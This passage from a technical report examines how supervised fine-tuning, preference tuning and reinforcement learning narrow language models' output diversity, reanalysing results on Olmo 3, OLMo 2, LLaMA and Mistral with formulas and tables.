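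The pattern across tasks also fits the explanation that the base model falls into loops. Of the 15 tasks, the four with the longest average outputs are also the four on which the base model has its lowest EAD: stories, two collections of prompts from chatbot conversations, and a task on predicting what code does. Long answers give a model more opportunity to fall into a loop. However, they would also lower EAD without any loops, because EAD corrects only partly for length. The base model may simply have written for longer, as the limit was 32,768 tokens.

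The appendix on length can't distinguish between these possibilities. It reports the average length for each task over all 13 models, so it doesn't show whether the base model wrote longer stories than the tuned models. It also relates length to embedding distance rather than to EAD.

In an appendix on temperature, Karouzos and colleagues reran the base model at its recommended temperature of 1, and its EAD on stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36. The four tasks with the longest outputs showed the largest differences, of 28 to 37%, compared with an average of 18% over all tasks. A low temperature therefore probably lowers the base model's lexical score, especially in long texts. But 0.36 is less than half of the tuned model's 0.80, so temperature alone does not seem to explain the gap.

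Even this comparison is imperfect, because the second run also lowered the nucleus threshold from 0.95 to 0.7, which would normally reduce variety. At 0.95, the base model might have scored higher than 0.36. Karouzos and colleagues did not rerun the tuned models.

There is also evidence that loops don't explain the benchmark's result. SFT trains a model on complete, well-formed answers, so it should remove most of the looping. In Olmo 3, the lexical score on stories did jump with SFT, from 0.23 to above 0.7. But in the benchmark's OLMo model, SFT changed lexical diversity very little, and the rise came with DPO. The two increases may therefore have different causes.

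A direct test would count the repeated phrases within each story, for base and tuned versions of the same model, at temperatures of 0.6 and 1. Guo et al. and Karouzos et al. pooled the *n*-grams from many stories, so their scores can't show whether a model repeats itself within a story or writes stories that are similar to each other.

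## Which training stages narrow the output, and how much of the loss is discarded errors

SFT and preference tuning can both narrow a model's output, and how much each narrows it depends on the training data and the stages before it. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks usually changes semantic diversity much less. Some of the lost variety is wrong or incoherent answers, but on most tasks where researchers can check correctness, the correct answers also become more alike.

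### How supervised fine-tuning narrows a model

In SFT, the loss for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token in the example answer. Training raises $p$, which takes probability away from other tokens, including equally good ones. If the prompt asks for a cat's name and the example answer is "Milo", putting probability on "Luna" does not reduce the loss. If many people wrote the examples, other answers will contain other names, but if one or two people wrote them all, training will keep raising the probability of the same choices.

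Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, propose that output narrows because the model learns the common patterns in the new data at the expense of the rare ones, and because it loses some of the variety it acquired in pretraining. They trained six models on Alpaca, a set of instructions whose answers came from a single OpenAI model, and measured Self-BLEU, which is higher when answers to the same prompt share more wording. For Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model, Self-BLEU rose from 11.4 to 22.5 on stories and from 12.7 to 44.5 on short instructions. Quality, on a five-point scale, also rose, from 3.9 to 4.8 on stories and from 3.8 to 4.2 on short instructions. Qwen3, which its developer had already tuned, was the only exception among the six, and only on stories.

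To test their explanation, they changed the loss. Focal loss gives more weight to tokens that the model still predicts badly, which should protect rare patterns, and GEM aims to limit forgetting. These changes hardly affected quality, but they lowered Mistral's Self-BLEU on short instructions from 44.5 with ordinary SFT to 29.3 with focal loss, 27.7 with GEM and 21.2 with the two combined.

These results fit the two proposed causes but don't establish them. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM is equivalent to ordinary SFT with a rescaled temperature, and that its ideal solution is an ordinary SFT model sampled at a higher temperature. Training stops before reaching that solution, but some of the gain may still come from flatter probabilities rather than better memory.

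Training on text from a single source can reduce diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), who also ran the Olmo 3 study, trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. SFT on human-written summaries of both gave a semantic diversity of 0.31. When a larger teacher model wrote the training summaries for the news articles, the score dropped to between 0.07 and 0.08 with methods that learn from a fixed set of answers. EAD, which they use to measure what they call syntactic diversity but which is lexical diversity in this report's terms, also fell from 0.86 to 0.51.

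The model had learned the teacher's template. About 10% of its summaries opened with "The article discusses" and continued through a fixed series of similar phrases, compared with 10.5% of the teacher's summaries and about 0.2% of the human ones. For DPO, the researchers also paired each teacher summary, as the preferred answer, with the human summary, as the rejected one, so this training pushed the model away from human writing as well as towards the teacher's.

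### What preference tuning optimises

RLHF trains a model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the SFT version. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how much that divergence costs.

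The best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the objective as $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. DPO aims for the same optimum.

When $\beta$ is small, small differences in reward have large effects. Kirk and colleagues set it to 0.05, which means an advantage of 0.1 in reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Two answers that started with equal probabilities would end at 0.88 and 0.12. Answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other, so a rare answer stays less likely than an equally good common one.

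Raters can also narrow a model without meaning to, if they tend to prefer familiar text. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, cite Zhang and colleagues (2025) for such a "typicality bias" in preference data. Suppose that several answers are equally good, but the reward includes an extra term $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which is higher for answers the starting model finds likely. The optimum then becomes

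$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

If $\alpha = \beta$, training squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. This is equivalent to applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole answers instead of single tokens. The numbers are invented, and the size of the real effect depends on how strong the bias is relative to $\beta$.

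Karouzos and colleagues' Olmo 3 study cites *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) for the stronger claim that the target distribution of this kind of objective has a single peak by construction. Based on the formula alone, the narrowing is a matter of degree, because every answer the starting model could produce keeps a probability above zero.

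### RLHF compared with SFT

In an early controlled test, Kirk and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with SFT on about 120,000 Reddit posts and their summaries. They then trained the resulting model further with RLHF, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. Because RLHF started from the SFT model, the difference between the two models comes from RLHF.

RLHF greatly reduced lexical and semantic diversity among outputs for the same prompt but left logical diversity about the same. It also reduced lexical and semantic diversity across prompts, but by much less. When the reward model was used to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model, the chosen summaries were at least about as diverse across prompts as ordinary SFT output, so selecting for high reward doesn't by itself explain the loss across prompts.

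Kirk and colleagues found that increasing $\beta$ reduced diversity within prompts further. This conflicts with the formula for the optimum, under which a larger $\beta$ should keep the model closer to its more varied SFT version. Real training may end far from the theoretical optimum, in which case the formula is a poor guide to the outcome.

The researchers saw no meaningful difference on general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts better than long ones. They also did not compare either model with the base model, so their result doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

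The domain-shift study found a change in the same direction. With training data from Reddit only, Karouzos and colleagues measured a semantic diversity of 0.46 after SFT and 0.24 after DPO. With the teacher's summaries, diversity was much higher after the reinforcement learning methods PPO (0.22) and GRPO (0.25), which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, than after DPO and similar methods. The researchers partly attribute this to the KL penalty. In the Olmo 3 study, however, they suggest that reinforcement learning recovered some diversity because it had no KL penalty. Neither study varied the penalty on its own, but Kirk and colleagues did, and their result favours the second explanation.

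### Stage by stage in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

Khoriaty and colleagues tested OLMo 2 7B after each training stage, with ten answers per prompt. They used a second base model, Qwen2.5 3B, to compute a score that reflects how unpredictable the last answer remains given the other nine. The score is lower for incoherent text. On general instructions, the average fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR, so about three quarters of the loss came with SFT.

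That share is probably too high, because the base model received the bare prompt while the tuned models received it in a chat format. According to Karouzos and colleagues' Olmo 3 study, *The Price of Format* (Yun et al., 2025) found that chat formats themselves reduce diversity. Peeperkorn and colleagues also tested OLMo 2, on stories, and found the larger drop at DPO by some measures.

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about contested values. They drew 16 answers per prompt, mostly for 500 prompts per task, and removed the models' reasoning before scoring the answers. The versions belong to three lines of training:

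- The Think line had SFT on reasoning examples from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- The Instruct line had the same three kinds of training, but its SFT data came from more sources, including several GPT models, and contained no reasoning.
- The RL-Zero line had reinforcement learning directly on the base model.

The table shows the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level.

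| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for Instruct is relative to the base model, but Instruct's training started from the Think model after SFT. Its SFT stage therefore raised diversity, from about 38% of the base level to about 62%. SFT on broader data can evidently increase the diversity of a model that earlier training has narrowed. Karouzos and colleagues write that Think lost more at SFT on all 15 tasks, but their detailed results show that Instruct lost more on two of them, IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) and WildBench (requests from real users).

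Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want varied output to take SFT data from several different models, but their final scores give this advice little support. DPO removed most of the diversity that the Instruct line had regained, leaving that line slightly below the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues accept that the data seems to affect when diversity is lost more than how much is lost by the end.

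The study can't separate the effect of the data from that of the method, because the two lines also differ in the number of sources, the presence of reasoning, the DPO pairs and the starting model. DPO may have removed little diversity in the Think line only because little was left. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one base model on the same number of examples and vary only the number of sources they come from.

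RL-Zero's 93% comes from models that had changed little in ability, as well as in variety, on GSM8K. They answered 50 to 61% of its maths problems correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. But one RL-Zero model improved from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Its overall semantic diversity there stayed slightly above the base model's, although its correct programs were more alike.

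The 62% loss is compatible with the benchmark's finding that SFT had little effect on OLMo, although Karouzos and colleagues present it as a challenge to the benchmark. The benchmark measured variety across prompts, while the Olmo 3 study measured it within them. Tuning can reduce variety within prompts much more than variety across them, as RLHF did in the test by Kirk and colleagues. The models and their SFT data also differed. Still, the Olmo 3 results show that one can't generalise from the benchmark to SFT as a whole. Applying the benchmark's measures to one answer per prompt from the existing Olmo 3 outputs would test the disagreement directly.

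### Whether the lost variety was only errors

Base models make more mistakes, and because mistakes vary, they can inflate a diversity score. An experiment by Karouzos and colleagues shows how. They made the Think models answer without reasoning first. In their table, the semantic diversity of summaries doubled on Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, and rose by a similar factor on two news datasets, which contradicts their statement that diversity did not recover on any task. The summaries also became much worse. An AI judge preferred the Reddit summaries to the human reference 12.5% of the time, down from 38%.

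Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that only variety among acceptable outputs is useful. They gave Llama models 108 programming prompts that described an input but left the program's purpose open, and sampled 32 programs for each prompt. They counted a program as valid if it returned a result for every test input without an error, and counted two valid programs as different if their results differed on at least one input.

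By this standard, tuned models were more diverse than base models, and preference-tuned models were more diverse than SFT models. Among the valid programs alone, however, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models did. Both can be true. In a hypothetical case, one model writes 8 valid programs out of 32, all different, and another writes 24 valid programs out of 32, in 12 identical pairs. The second model repeats itself more but still produces more distinct programs, 12 against 8.

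The pairwise version of the measure also counts a valid and an invalid program as different. If 16 of the 32 programs were valid and those 16 were identical, the score would still be 0.52. Some of the tuned models' advantage may therefore reflect validity alone.

Shypula and colleagues got a similar result on 100 story prompts, using an AI judge to assess both quality and similarity. When they ignored quality, the preference-tuned models' stories were more alike than those of the SFT and base models. Lexical diversity, measured with EAD on four-word sequences, rose with preference tuning, as it did in the benchmark's stories.

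Karouzos and colleagues attribute a related view, that the loss is just quality control, to Lake, Choi and Durrett, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025). To test it, they calculated semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, first for all 16 answers and then for only the correct ones. If tuning had removed only errors, the score for correct answers would not fall. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. Its last column, calculated from the published averages, divides the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

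| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
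| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues give lower shares in their text: 83% for IFEval, 57 to 64% for maths, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. They don't explain the difference. For MBPP, errors account for most of the loss by the higher figure but only a minority of it by the lower one.

The two extreme results are also the least reliable. The base model solved only 23 of the 164 HumanEval problems (14%) at least once in 16 attempts. Its score for correct programs is therefore based on at most those 23 problems, which were presumably easy, while the Instruct model's score covers almost the whole set. On IFEval, an answer counts as correct if it meets constraints such as a required format, so a rambling or irrelevant answer can pass. Some of the 91% may therefore still be bad text that tuning removed.

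Variety can also help on tasks with a single right answer. On MATH-Algebra, the Think model without its reasoning and one RL-Zero model were each right about 49% of the time. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 7 points for the Think model and by 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct solutions were twice as varied. A likely reason for the larger gain is that the RL-Zero model's errors were more scattered, so the correct answer won the vote more often. Karouzos and colleagues credit the variety of correct solutions instead, but this explanation is less likely because a vote counts only final answers, so differently worded correct solutions can't help directly.

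Stories have no answer key, so the same split can't be made for them. An AI judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, while their semantic diversity fell by 63%. These pairwise comparisons can't show whether the base model's 16 attempts included good ideas that the tuned models no longer produce.
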